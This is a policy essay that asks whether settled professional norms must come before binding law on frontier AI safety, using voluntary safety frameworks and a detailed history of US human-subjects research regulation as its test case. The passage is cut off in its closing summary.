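# Whether Professional Norms Must Come Before Binding Law for Frontier AI Safety

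## What the claim says and how past cases can test it

On the norms-first view, law on a technology is effective only if professional norms have already been settled for some time. The people who build and use the technology first work out how to do so safely, and legislators then write those norms into statute.

The view became a practical question for AI in late 2023, when the companies that train the most capable models began to publish voluntary safety policies. Some people see those policies as the groundwork for good law, while others see them as an excuse for delaying it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, in 2025, so the dispute is now partly about existing laws.

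### Norms, promises and laws

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that practitioners share, mostly follow, and enforce on one another without a legal duty. For example, newspaper reporters ask a person they are about to criticise for comment before they publish, and an editor may hold a story if the reporter has not done so. Reporters still differ on how long to wait for an answer, and some barely wait when a rival is about to print. A settled norm is a professional norm that practitioners agree on, can apply to a concrete case, and usually obey even when doing so is against their own interests. Protecting a confidential source comes close to meeting this definition, as reporters have gone to jail rather than give up a name.

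A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a firm or person has no legal duty to make and can withdraw. For example, a newspaper might announce that it will correct every error within a day. It can make that promise alone, and outsiders can learn whether the promise reflects a norm only by watching what the paper and its rivals do over the following years. Binding law is a statute, regulation or court ruling that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. Under libel law, for example, a court can order a newspaper to pay damages.

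Self-regulation means rules that an industry or profession writes and polices for itself. Codification means writing an existing voluntary practice into binding law. Governments can write voluntary rules too. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, gives the example of Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued in June 2026. It asks developers to submit unreleased models for federal review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order rules out mandatory licensing and carries no penalty, so it does not bind developers.

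The claim concerns law written for a particular technology. General law applies to a new technology from the first day. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Peter Wildeford describes a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 statute on robocalls.

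A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its frontier safety framework is a published document describing how it will assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe from its models. Anthropic issued one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary in the ninth version, from July 2026.

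Many of these frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Suppose a model's advice could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and would have to protect the model's files from theft. A developer that could not do both should neither deploy nor keep the model. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks whether a developer did what its framework or the law requires.

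### Three versions of the claim

People who say that norms should come before law can mean quite different things, and people who disagree with them often reject only one of these:

- Necessity: no law on a technology works unless settled norms came first.
- Help: settled norms make a later law more likely to work, but a law can work without them.
- Harm: waiting for norms to settle does more damage than legislating earlier with whatever people know at the time.

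The help version and the harm version can both be true. Two years of voluntary trials may improve a statute, but the injuries during those two years may outweigh the improvement. The necessity version is harder to combine with the harm version, because if no law could have worked before the norms settled, waiting for them did not deprive the public of a working law.

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between versions of the claim. Evidence that trials improve laws supports the help version. A legislator who concludes from it that no law should pass yet has switched to the necessity version without saying so, or has assumed that waiting does little harm. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that some people do draw that conclusion, citing the immaturity of AI risk management as a reason to delay regulation while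 development continues without restriction.

### The argument for norms first

A legislature cannot sensibly require a practice that nobody has shown to work. For example, the ideal test of whether an AI model helps people build biological weapons would give untrained people a laboratory, the model and an instruction to build one, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that test. Evaluators can instead have people make a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model exam questions about biology, which is quick. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of work. A law that ordered developers to "test for weapons capability" would leave open the hard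 choice of which test to use, and a law that specified the exam questions would probably require the wrong one.

An early rule may also lock in the wrong practice. A company can revise its policy whenever it learns something, but a legislature needs a new majority for every change. Karnofsky points out that even handing the details to an agency is hard to reverse, because taking its powers away can require another political battle. Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. Full reviews under the act sometimes take more than four or five years, and Wildeford believes they have delayed the clean-energy projects that an environmental law ought to favour.

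Drawing on these worries, Wildeford describes a sequence from voluntary policy to law. A single company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did. Companies then make joint pledges with governments, such as the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Whatever proves workable becomes industry best practice. If too few firms follow it, or if it falls short, legislators codify it and perhaps add requirements. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent and calls demonstrating a practice in a voluntary setting "crucial" for codifying it.

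That word alone would suggest that Wildeford holds the necessity version, but Wildeford also warns that AI may be moving too fast for the sequence, and that governments may have to step in earlier than usual and accept "risks of bad trade-offs". Someone who thought early law useless would not recommend that. Wildeford holds the help version as a general rule and leans towards the harm version for AI.

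Norms can also gain legal force without a statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what comparable companies do. If most careful developers have adopted a safeguard, a developer's failure to adopt it can become evidence of negligence. This gives the help version some support, though courts mainly use norms this way after somebody has been hurt.

Karnofsky's emphasis changed over a few months. In his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he described if-then commitments as early trials of possible regulation and sketched a timetable. More companies would publish commitments and try them out for one or two years, formal standards and third-party audits would follow, and then regulation would be based on the commitments that had proved practical, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now". That would have put the earliest such rules in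 about autumn 2026. At the time, he thought it was probably too early for law to prescribe particular if-then commitments. But he also wrote that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves.

By December 2024 he was arguing openly against waiting for maturity, which he thought could take decades. He proposed light laws that could pass sooner:

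- a duty to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as third-party audits, while companies fill in the details;
- public institutes with expert staff and limited powers, which legislators could enlarge or cut back later;
- statutes that shape which lawsuits people can bring over AI harms, and leave the judgment of each case to the courts.

So Karnofsky holds the help version about detailed requirements and the harm version about law as such. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled hoping that company practices would be a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and the best available option if it was weak. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky has since concluded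 that the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the same idea of a trial run in his prepared remarks for the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, which is again the help version of the claim. By June 2026, he wanted government to have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe technology, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

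Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues start from nearly the same facts as the norms-first camp but propose a different order. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), they distinguish principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, from rules, such as a duty to run a named test by a named protocol. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and can encourage box-ticking. Because safety practices are still new, they recommend that law begin mostly with principles, backed by close oversight from regulators and outside auditors, and become more specific as best practices emerge. For example, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, before deploying it.

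Schuett and colleagues therefore reject necessity. They want binding law while norms are still unsettled, and they accept the help version only for the details of that law. They state that their scheme depends on a demanding assumption, that regulators who know too little to write detailed rules can still judge whether a company's own practices are adequate. If that is wrong, companies would in effect regulate themselves despite a legal duty to be "safe". This is why they stress the urgency of building regulators' expertise.

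The Schuett chapter makes it easier to see a gap in the argument for norms first. A legislature needs evidence that a practice works, but it does not obviously need a profession to have agreed on the practice. A government laboratory, a foreign regulator, or one careful firm whose rivals ignore it could run the trial.

Liu's main example of a voluntary scheme that later became binding supports this. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. Officials reorganised federal agencies' annual audits around it in 2016, and in 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave the agencies 90 days to report on how they were applying it, with their technology budgets at risk. Several states, including Ohio, later gave companies that follow such standards a defence in lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for private operators of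 critical infrastructure. Liu cites the case as support for testing rules in voluntary form before enforcing them, which is the help version, and adds that enforcement does not follow automatically. But because a public agency led the drafting and the government enforced the framework through its control of budgets, the case is better evidence for testing rules before mandating them than for developing professional norms before law.

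### The Collingridge dilemma

Both sides draw on a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Supporters of norms first tend to emphasize the early lack of knowledge, while their opponents emphasize the later difficulty of control.

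The dilemma does not establish whether acting early or waiting does more harm. Collingridge did not recommend waiting. The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from his book include keeping several technical options open, making a technology easier to control, and preferring decisions that people can correct. Applied to statutes, the last remedy favours early laws that expire soon or are easy to amend, an option that is left out when the choice is only between "now" and "later".

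*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, during which industrial democracies managed many risks well. This record refutes the extreme reading, that control always comes too early or too late, but is consistent with the milder one, that the tension makes control harder. Control went better where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new factory process emitted pollutants that chemists already understood. It went worse where the mechanism was new, the risk depended on how people responded, or the technology's capabilities were diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to fit these harder cases, at least for the risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

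### The argument against waiting

A firm that tests carefully can lose money to competitors that don't. Wildeford describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented figures, two developers each earn 3 if both pay for careful testing and 2 if neither does. If only one pays, it earns 1 and its rival earns 4. Each developer therefore earns more by skipping the tests, whether its rival tests (4 instead of 3) or not (2 instead of 1). Both skip them and earn 2, when they could have earned 3. A legal penalty of 2 for skipping would make testing the better choice for both at once.

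This matters to the norms-first view because a settled norm is one that people usually obey even when doing so is against their interests. In a market like the one in the example, the norm may never settle, and a legislature that waits for it may wait indefinitely. The primer for the Carnegie Endowment concedes part of the point by suggesting escape clauses, which let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause may be reasonable for the company, but it releases the company just when a settled norm would have to hold.

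Despite this example, norms can survive competition. Reporters compete too, and they protect their sources, partly because colleagues and future sources would shun anyone who did not. Whether norms survive depends on whether practitioners can punish one another, and frontier developers seem to have few ways to do that. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance schemes, finds no forum where the companies must justify their safety decisions, and notes that when one of them weakens its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. According to Wildeford, Google has already cited competition in withdrawing its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

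A different objection concerns learning from failure. Safety law has often followed disasters. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford worries that an AI catastrophe might be too large, or might spread too fast, for anyone to benefit from the lesson. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly cautions in its regulatory history that regulation that lags and then catches up counts as a success only if the damage in between is neither sudden nor irreversible.

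How strongly this objection supports early law depends on what the law contains. It most strongly supports laws that require evidence to be disclosed or let an authority stop a release. It gives much less support to early laws that prescribe technical safeguards in detail, because if nobody knows which safeguard would prevent the catastrophe, legislators could prescribe one that would not.

Companies also decide how strict the norms are, because they write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests by which outsiders will judge them. If legislators codify these norms, they copy their strictness along with their form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from tobacco. The first US regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required one line on the pack warning that smoking might be hazardous. Companies had lobbied for that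 line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The report explicitly does not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

Defenders of the norms-first view can fairly reply that legislators can take the method from industry and set the level themselves, which is roughly what Karnofsky meant by a floor. Schuett and colleagues likewise accept that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but deny that developers' incentives match the public interest. The reply works only if someone outside the companies knows enough to judge what the level should be.

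### Early choices are hard to undo

The California report, which experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, makes a point that both sides can use. Early choices about a technology, including how to govern it, create path dependency, meaning that later decisions build on them until changing course becomes very hard. The main example is the internet. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and reached 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the network became commercial it was too late to secure its foundations.

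Supporters of norms first can rightly answer that a bad early statute also becomes hard to change. The internet example still helps their opponents more, because the insecure design came from practitioners' working conventions, not from a premature statute. Policymakers in that period reacted to single incidents and left the structure alone. Waiting for practitioners to settle their norms therefore also has lasting effects, since those norms may be bad and may prove as hard to remove as a law.

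This gives the harm version limited support. Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill. They warn that the opportunity to set up governance may not last, and they quote an international scientific report on AI that describes an "evidence dilemma", in which measures based on thin evidence may prove useless but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Their recommendations lean towards laws that generate evidence, such as duties to disclose information and report harmful incidents. Those laws need less prior agreement on safe practice than most, and are easier to correct.

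### Four questions for every case

History can test some of this, provided that each case answers the same questions under the same definitions.

1. Did norms exist before the law? The evidence has to predate the law, and it should show what practitioners did as well as what they published.
2. Were the norms settled? Practitioners must have agreed on them, been able to apply them to a concrete case, and usually obeyed them when it was costly. A code that everybody signed and few followed fails.
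3. What brought the law about? Legislators may have codified a practice that worked, or reacted to one that had failed. A disaster, a scandal or a foreign law may have moved them. If a scandal produced the law, the existence of earlier norms may have had little to do with it.
4. Did the law work? There are three measures: compliance, meaning that the people covered obeyed; harm, meaning that the injury it aimed at became rarer or milder than it would otherwise have been; and durability, meaning that the law stayed in force and remained useful as the technology changed.

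A law can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another. Companies may comply fully with a law that requires nothing useful, and the next legislature may repeal a law that reduces harm. Anyone who calls a law effective therefore has to say on which measures.

Once these questions are answered, the necessity claim can be tested directly. The claim is that every effective law had settled norms before it, so one law that worked without them is enough to refute it. No other combination does. A law that lacked prior norms and failed is the result we would expect if the claim were true. A law that had settled norms and still failed shows only that norms are not sufficient, and nobody in this debate has claimed that they are.

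A defender can still claim that norms are necessary by deciding, after the fact, that some loose custom counted as a settled norm or that the successful law was not really effective. Defining these terms beforehand mostly prevents this. A defender can also legitimately narrow the claim, saying that norms are necessary for technologies like AI even if they were not for others. They must then explain how AI differs in a way that affects whether law can work.

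The help version is a claim about the size of an effect, which a few chosen cases cannot measure. Suppose, for illustration, that four of five laws with prior norms worked, and two of three without them did. The rates are 80 and 67 percent, so norms appear to help modestly. If one law in the first group were reclassified as a failure, its rate would drop to 60 percent, and norms would appear to do harm. Historians also tend to write about laws that became famous, for their success or for the scandal behind them, and to overlook dull cases.

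Even a larger sample would not rule out the possibility that the same conditions produce both good norms and good laws. When everyone understands how a hazard causes harm, practitioners can easily agree on precautions and legislators can easily require them. The law might then have worked just as well without the norms. Cases can still show how a norm contributed, for instance by giving legislators a tested text or by training inspectors who knew what to look for.

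The harm version requires a judgment about what would have happened if the law had come earlier. Researchers can often count the people hurt while a legislature waited. To attribute those injuries to the delay, they also have to show that an earlier law could have been passed and that, based on what was known at the time, it would have prevented them.

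## Medical research: professional codes, scandal and the law of 1974

Medical research, which at first looks like the best case for putting norms before law, is weaker evidence than the order of events suggests. Governments and medical associations had been writing codes for experiments on people for more than seventy years when the US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. The Act required committees to review experiments in advance, and hundreds of hospitals and universities already had them. But many researchers had not followed the codes, and most of the committees existed because a government agency had made them a condition of its grants.

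### The codes, from Prussia to Helsinki

The earliest rules came from ministries, not doctors. In the 1890s Albert Neisser, a professor in Breslau, injected women and girls with serum from syphilis patients without asking them, and some later developed syphilis. A disciplinary court fined him. In December 1900 the Prussian minister in charge of medical affairs told the heads of clinics to forbid non-therapeutic procedures on minors, and on adults who had not clearly consented after being told of the possible harms. The directive did not cover experiments that a doctor could describe as treatment.

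Germany's interior minister issued broader guidelines on 28 February 1931, the year after a contaminated tuberculosis vaccine killed more than 70 infants in Lübeck. Doctors now generally needed informed consent for new treatments as well as for pure experiments, and could not run any experiment that endangered a person under 18. According to *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation*, an encyclopedia entry that reprints the text, the guidelines stayed in force until 1945, so they formally applied while German doctors were killing concentration-camp prisoners in the name of research. This shows that a published code is a poor guide to what doctors do, but it is weak evidence about codes in normal times, because a murderous state would probably have ignored a statute too.

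American judges tried those doctors at Nuremberg, and in their judgment of August 1947 they set out ten principles, the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Others require that an experiment promise useful results that no other method could yield, and that its risk not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The judges saw themselves as stating principles that already existed. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Historical Background* quotes them as saying that even the defenders of human experimentation all agreed on certain basic rules.

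The court relied largely on Andrew Ivy for information about American practice. Ivy, a physiologist, advised the prosecutors on behalf of the American Medical Association. According to ACHRE, a federal advisory committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments in the 1990s, Ivy returned from a first trip in 1946 and reported that the prosecutors seemed confused about the ethics of experiments. The association's trustees asked him for a written summary. The National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) recounts that the association adopted its first code of research ethics that same year, while the trial was getting under way. Ivy then described the rules to the court as the profession's existing practice.

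Practice was less uniform than that. ACHRE interviewed leading researchers from the 1940s and 1950s and found that they distinguished between healthy volunteers and sick patients. For volunteers, they could cite a tradition of consent that went back at least to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments around 1900, while with patients they worked in a tradition of trusting the doctor's wisdom and good intentions. So something like a professional norm of consent existed for healthy subjects, but much less of one for patients already in a researcher's care.

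The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964) brought the written rules closer to that practice. When research was part of a patient's treatment, the doctor was to obtain consent if possible and if "consistent with patient psychology". The American Medical Association's 1966 guidelines lacked the Helsinki rule that subjects could withdraw at any time, but they added a restriction limiting research on children to studies for which competent adults would not be suitable.

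Nobody had the job of reconciling the professional codes. In *Report on Charge III*, a federal panel's 1973 review of research rules, Katz, Brown and colleagues called such codes "unelaborated tablets of exhortation". They thought the growing number of codes amounted to a tacit admission that investigators could not regulate themselves.

### How far researchers followed the codes

In January 1960 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, paid a Boston University institute to study how researchers handled these questions. *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel 1972), a history based partly on interviews with the officials involved, reports the results of the institute's 1962 survey of 86 departments of medicine. Of the 52 departments that replied, nine had a written procedure, but only two of these procedures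 applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

Fifteen years after Nuremberg, about 4 percent of the departments that answered the survey had general written rules, and fewer than a third used consent forms. A doctor can obtain consent without a form, so the survey is better evidence about procedures than about conduct. But if departments had been applying a code to their own experiments, more of them would probably have written down how they did so. There is also no reason to think the 34 departments that did not reply were more careful.

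A case from 1963 better shows whether doctors enforced the rules on one another. Chester Southam, a cancer researcher, and Emanuel Mandel, the director of medicine at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, arranged for patients there to be injected with live cancer cells. They told the patients that the procedure was experimental but did not mention cancer. New York's Board of Regents, the state licensing authority, found both men guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation for a year. The board had the power to end a career, and AI development has no equivalent authority. But Southam's colleagues in the American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967 and president the year after, as ACHRE notes.

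Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published the best-known evidence in June 1966. "Ethics and Clinical Research" described 22 experiments at prominent institutions in which investigators had "risked the health or the life of their subjects" (quoted in Harvard Magazine, *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist*, 2017). Many subjects had never had the risk properly explained to them, and some did not know they were in an experiment. Southam's injections were among the examples. In another experiment, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, which can lead to rheumatic fever.

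Beecher had started with 17 examples and soon had 50, which he cut to 22 for publication. Because he went looking for bad studies, the 22 cannot show how common such studies were. He also judged that 12 of 100 consecutive studies published in 1964 seemed unethical, a rough estimate that the historian David Rothman discusses in *Strangers at the Bedside*. Beecher based this estimate on his own reading of published papers, and the researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it. The leader of one penicillin study objected that nobody had known for certain that the drug worked until his own team published its results in 1954. However, the sociologist Bernard Barber and his colleagues later interviewed researchers about their own work and similarly concluded that most seemed to keep to high standards, but "a significant minority may not".

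The profession did not welcome Beecher's evidence. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected an earlier version of the paper, and some colleagues accused him of breaking professional etiquette by raising the matter in public. Beecher did not want much regulation. In 1959 he had written that most rules on human experiments were likely to do more harm than good, and in 1961 he objected when the Army wanted to write consent requirements into its research contracts. He doubted that truly informed consent was easy to get, and put more trust in conscientious investigators.

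Doctors also disagreed about how the codes applied. From the 1950s Saul Krugman deliberately infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. In 1971 Stephen Goldby, a doctor, wrote to the *Lancet* that the work was unjustifiable, and its editors agreed. The editors of the two leading American journals defended Krugman. He pointed out that parents had consented, that several medical boards had approved the study and that hepatitis was already widespread at Willowbrook. He also maintained that his work conformed to the World Medical Association's code. The norm was not settled if a researcher could cite the code in defence of infecting children and leading editors disagreed about whether he was right.

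### The drug law of 1962 and the review policy of 1966

While the codes multiplied, NIH developed a review procedure for the research hospital it opened in Bethesda, Maryland, in 1953. Under rules issued that November, a committee of scientists reviewed every project on healthy volunteers, most of whom belonged to religious groups and served as an obligation of their faith. The committee reviewed projects on patients only if someone referred them as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted practice. Subjects had to consent in writing if the hazard was unusual. Frankel found that officials had deliberately excluded most research on patients because they thought it intrusive to come between doctor and patient, although Katz and colleagues describe the review as covering all human research at the hospital.

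NIH set no such rules for outside researchers who received its grants. In the late 1950s it considered applying the Nuremberg Code or a similar code to them, but gave up largely because nobody could write one code that suited every kind of biomedical experiment.

Congress legislated first on drugs. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, it passed the Drug Amendments of 1962, which required researchers to obtain consent from people on whom they tested experimental drugs. Researchers could skip consent if they thought it was not feasible or, in their professional judgment, contrary to the subject's interests. This exception left the decision to the people the clause was meant to restrain, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) narrowed it by regulation in 1966. The law had no settled norm behind it, but it was weak mainly because Congress deferred to professional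 judgment, not because it came too early. According to Frankel, the debate over the clause also showed NIH officials how inadequate their own guidelines were, so here a law helped to improve practice.

James Shannon, the director of NIH, was already uneasy because a university surgeon had transplanted an animal kidney into a person without consulting anyone. The operation had no real prospect of helping the patient or producing new knowledge. Shannon had one of his officials, Robert Livingston, study the problem. Livingston reported in November 1964 that there was no generally accepted professional code for clinical research. But he advised against an NIH code, which he thought would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" research, and said it would be better if a body outside government wrote one.

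This was close to a pure norms-first argument, and Shannon called it "wholly unsatisfactory". He agreed that the field needed a statement of principles, but did not think that a recommendation to write one gave him anything to act on. His solution was to require a procedure even though researchers had not agreed on principles. Under the policy that Surgeon General William Stewart issued on 8 February 1966, the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, would fund no research on human beings unless a committee of the investigator's colleagues reviewed it first. As Stewart (1966), in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*, set out, the committee had to judge three things:

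- the rights and welfare of the subjects;
- the methods of obtaining informed consent;
- the risks and potential medical benefits.

That July, a revision barred anyone with a vested interest in a project from reviewing it and let each institution give one general assurance for all its grants. The Service did not define "informed consent" precisely, because its lawyers found little precedent and its officials did not want to obstruct research.

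The policy came out four months before Beecher's article, so the article cannot have caused it, though Beecher had already presented his criticisms at a conference in 1965. Shannon remembered little opposition to the policy. By 1973 more than 700 institutions had set up committees, and Barber's group estimated that 85 percent of the committees in its survey reviewed all of their institution's clinical research, whoever paid for it. The 85 percent figure suggests that committee review was becoming a norm, but this happened after the government had threatened to withhold money, so it is a poor example of professionals regulating themselves.

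### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

The worst case was a study by the Public Health Service itself, which from 1932 followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease developed without treatment. The researchers did not tell the men that they had syphilis, and most of the men believed they were being treated for "bad blood". *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* recounts that the researchers withheld penicillin when it became available in the late 1940s.

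The 1966 policy covered only research that outside institutions did with the Service's grants. The Service extended committee review to its own research in 1967, but the study continued. Peter Buxtun, a Service employee, protested to his superiors in 1966 and 1968. A panel of doctors considered the matter in 1969 and decided to continue the study. Buxtun eventually told a journalist, and the Associated Press broke the story in July 1972.

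The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, to which the Service belonged, appointed an outside panel, and the panel asked a subcommittee under Jay Katz of Yale to judge the existing rules. Katz and colleagues found that Tuskegee was not an isolated case. They considered committee review an important advance and wanted to keep it, but they listed serious defects. The standards were vague, so each committee had to work out for itself how to weigh a risk to a patient against a gain in knowledge. Committees did not publish their decisions and often neglected projects after approving them. Consent was "far too often obtained in form alone and not in substance". The panel asked Congress for a permanent national board, independent of the department, to write detailed policy for all federally supported research.

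Senator Jacob Javits wanted to put most of the department's existing policy into statute, which would have been codification in the plain sense. Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed a separate agency with powers like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Senator Walter Mondale asked for a study. Meanwhile, the department proposed its own regulations in October 1973 and issued them on 30 May 1974. The National Research Act followed on 12 July. It made review boards a statutory requirement for institutions that sought Public Health Service research funds. It also created a temporary commission to advise the department, but did not create the permanent board.

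*Certificates of confidentiality*, a history of research privacy law, says the 1972 press reports prompted the Act. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* also cites other scandals and the alarm Beecher had caused among doctors. Neither suggests that Congress acted because researchers had agreed on their norms.

Congress required review boards in 1974, but agreement on the principles that the boards now apply came later. One of the commission's tasks was to identify the ethical principles that should underlie research on people, and it set them out in the Belmont Report, dated September 1978 and officially published in April 1979. The report has three principles: respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires researchers to limit harm and weigh it against benefit; and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains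 from it. The department rewrote its regulations in 1981 to reflect them. In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared text published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991).

### How a review board works

An institutional review board is a committee that must approve a study before it begins. The researcher submits a plan describing who the subjects will be, how they will be recruited, what will happen to them and what information the consent form will contain. The board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on projects in which they have a conflict of interest.

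The board asks whether the researcher has kept the risks as low as possible, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and whether the subjects are chosen fairly and will understand what they are agreeing to. For example, a board might allow a trial of a new blood-pressure drug only if the consent form tells patients about the standard drugs they could take instead. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a refusal. It can also suspend a study that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. If an institution ignores the rules, the government can cut off its funds.

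Much of this comes from NIH. Its 1953 rules already required group review before work began and written consent for unusual hazards. The 1966 policy added the local committee, the ban on reviewers with a vested interest and the institution's written assurance. The 1974 regulations added a requirement that some committee members come from outside the institution, which partly answered the complaint that researchers were judging their friends.

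### Whether the earlier rules helped the law or delayed it

This history supports the version of the norms-first claim that says norms help binding law. Institutions had already used committee review for eight years, so legislators did not have to invent it. Staff knew how to run it, and critics such as Katz could point to specific faults. Without that experience, a national requirement would probably have met more resistance and produced worse committees.

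But Congress drew mostly on the procedure of a government funder. The professional codes contributed the idea of informed consent and much of the vocabulary, and researchers had some reason to take them seriously because courts in malpractice cases looked to professional custom. But the codes had little direct legal effect. The legal scholar George Annas, whose work ACHRE cites, found no majority opinion of an American court before 1973 that expressly referred to the Nuremberg Code.

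The claim that waiting for codes does harm is harder to test. About 25 years passed between the arrival of penicillin and the end of the Tuskegee study, but the codes themselves probably caused little of that delay. Officials held back from regulating because they trusted researchers' judgment, thought the problem too varied for general rules, and believed that grants should come without conditions. Livingston's report shows how hope for a professional code could support that restraint, but Shannon overrode his advice little more than a year later.

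Congress could have acted earlier, as it did in 1962 when thalidomide prompted it to pass the consent clause. Whether an earlier law would have prevented the abuse at Tuskegee depends on what it contained. The 1962 clause covered drug tests, and the Tuskegee researchers were withholding a drug, not testing one. A general requirement for committee review might not have helped either, because the Public Health Service had one on paper from 1967 and its doctors still chose to continue. An independent board with the power to stop experiments, as Humphrey and Katz wanted, would have had a better chance. The case for earlier law is stronger for other experiments, such as Southam's, where a committee with outside members might well have asked why the word "cancer" had to be kept from the patients.

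### Whether review boards protect subjects

How well review boards protect people remains unsettled, because nobody has compared institutions that review their experiments with similar ones that do not. No experiment as long and deceptive as Tuskegee seems to have begun under the 1974 rules. However, patients became less deferential in the same years, and journals began to refuse studies that no board had approved, so the boards cannot be the only cause. A University of Michigan survey for the national commission found that investigators with more experience of review committees tended to submit better proposals, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. They found a good deal about how boards differ, but concluded that researchers still had to find out how well boards protect people.

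Some boards have clearly failed. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented a company and a surgical gel and submitted a plan to test the gel on patients. A commercial review board in Colorado approved it, though two others had turned it down. A study by researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital found that many boards did not require members to disclose their ties to industry (Harvard Gazette, 2009).

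Critics also complain that boards produce paperwork that gets in the way of useful research. They often cite a programme in which intensive-care units in Michigan followed a short checklist when inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 the federal office that oversees review boards decided that the programme counted as research on human subjects and needed full review. Data collection stopped until the office reversed its decision a few months later. Boards can also exclude people from trials in order to protect them. *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* (2025) describes how protective measures have sometimes kept out minority and vulnerable groups, so that doctors know less about how to treat them.

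These criticisms are more compatible than they may seem. A board can check a consent form far more easily than a frightened patient's understanding of it, so mandatory review tends to produce paperwork whether or not it makes anyone safer. Katz and colleagues saw this problem in 1973, and the Act did not solve it.

### The four questions

1. Did norms exist before the law? Yes. Written codes went back to 1900, American researchers had a tradition of asking healthy volunteers for consent, and NIH had used group review since 1953.
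2. Were the norms settled? Not for research on patients. The codes conflicted, leading doctors disagreed about how to apply them, and few departments had written procedures in 1962. Committee review was common by 1974, but largely because grants depended on it.
3. What brought the law about? The exposure of Tuskegee gave Congress the reason to act. The content came mainly from a federal agency's existing policy, so the Act was partly codification.
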